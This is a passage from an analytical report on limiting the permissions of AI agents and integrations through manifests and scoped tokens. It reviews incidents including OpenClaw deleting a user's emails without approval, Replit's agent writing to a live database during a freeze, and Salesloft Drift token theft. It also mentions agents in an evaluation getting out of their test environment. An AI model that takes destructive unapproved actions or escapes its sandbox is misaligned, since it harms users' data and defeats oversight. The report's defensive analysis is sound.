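The agent could do harm because it had permission to change the mailbox, which an agent doesn't need in order to make suggestions. OpenClaw was using gog, a command-line program for Google's services. According to the January 2026 manual on pkg.go.dev's *gogcli* (2026) page, gog's standard sign-in requested full access to Gmail, including permanent deletion. Google tells developers to request that scope only if their application has to delete mail immediately, without using the trash. The manual also describes a read-only sign-in, under which any attempt to make changes fails. Yue's sign-in can't have been read-only, because the agent moved the emails.

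With a read-only token, Google would have refused every deletion, whatever the model had forgotten. Of the four cases, this is the clearest one for a manifest, because the list of permissions is short, the task is fully known in advance, and the service already offers the permission needed. Gmail also has a scope that lets an application move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently. That scope wouldn't have stopped the agent, but it would have kept the damage reversible.

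Yue presumably meant to approve the agent's suggestions and then let it carry them out, which requires write access. Ideally, the agent would then get permission to delete only the approved messages. Gmail's scopes can't be limited to particular messages, so a gateway would have to check each deletion against the approved list.

Afterwards, OpenClaw apologised and recorded in its memory, as a "hard rule", that it must get approval first. That rule is another instruction, which the agent could lose in the same way. The changes to gog are more useful. pkg.go.dev now lists a read-only switch for individual commands and a sign-in that can read and send mail but not modify the mailbox. Because the agent writes the commands, the switch limits it only if other software adds the switch every time. Google enforces the limits of the narrower sign-in regardless of what the agent writes.

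### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Outsiders can also use a program's permissions without deceiving it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many OpenClaw users have left its administrative page open to the internet. The Salesloft Drift theft shows how much damage such exposure can do when a program has standing access to company data.

Drift is a chat application that companies use to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, by granting it OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data. The records covered customers, sales prospects, users and support cases, and the attackers searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. CPO Magazine's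 *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that the theft affected up to 700 Salesloft customers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

The attackers used Drift's permission to read Salesforce records. Drift plausibly needed some of this access, because a sales chat tool has to look up the person using the chat. It is less clear that Drift needed support cases, or thousands of records at once. The stolen records also gave the attackers more access than the permission suggests, since a cloud key in a support case can open a different system.

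A manifest enforced by a gateway around Drift would not have helped, because somebody with a stolen token can contact Salesforce directly. Only limits that the service applies to the token still work after a theft. For example, on 9 August the attackers used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the attackers could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, and no others in the same organisation. A narrower grant in Salesforce would similarly have reduced the theft without preventing it.

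Earlier expiry would have been of limited help. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) points out that such tokens can provide lasting access without a password or a second login step. Expiring a token when a task ends works well for an agent that summarises issues once a day, but a chat tool that answers visitors around the clock always needs a valid token. A cap on the number of records per hour seems more promising, because looking up one visitor takes far fewer records than exporting a whole customer list. Nobody has tested how much harm such a cap would have prevented.

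Even an advisory manifest could have made the clean-up easier. Salesloft first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, the investigators extended the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift, and told customers to review all their connections. An organisation with an up-to-date list of what it had granted could have done that review quickly. Saltzer and Schroeder expected least privilege to help investigations in this way.

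### What case reports can't show

We can't estimate how often such harms occur from these four cases, because nobody knows how many similar agents ran without trouble in the same months, or how many deleted something that their owners never reported. Publicity also depends on who is affected. People are more interested when a safety researcher loses control of an agent than when an accountant does. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post had close to 10 million views. The GitHub case became public because a security company went looking for it.

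Case reports cannot show how many harms manifests have already prevented. When a read-only token blocks a deletion, the only trace is usually a refused call in a log, which goes unreported. Counting incidents would therefore understate the usefulness of manifests. To estimate their effect, researchers would need logs of refused calls and a way to tell dangerous calls from legitimate work that the manifest had wrongly blocked.

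The reports also tend to omit or misstate the details that matter for permissions. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a malfunctioning agent that ignored commands but doesn't mention what access it had. At the Barcelona conference that Ahmed covers, a speaker said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, although the screenshots show it sparing recent messages and those on a list to keep. Windows Central writes that Replit's agent deleted a company's code base, but it deleted the database. Somebody who relied on such summaries could easily misjudge which permission to remove.

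The judgements in the table are therefore inferences from the access each program had, since nobody has rerun these incidents with a manifest in place. They also assume that the boundary enforcing the manifest would hold, although agents in a July 2026 evaluation got beyond their test environment.

| Case | Permission that did the harm | Did the task need it? | Would an enforced manifest have stopped it? |
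| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub tool server (demonstration) | Reading private repositories and writing to a public one | No | Yes, if limited to one repository. Probably not, if written for all the user's work |
| Replit's coding agent | Writing to the live database | Not during the freeze. Development needed write access to the same database | Yes, if read-only during the freeze. Otherwise only after Replit separated the databases |
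| OpenClaw and the inbox | Changing the mailbox | No, only for a later step | Yes, with a read-only token |
| Salesloft Drift | Reading customer records in Salesforce | Partly | No, but limits attached to the token would have reduced the loss |
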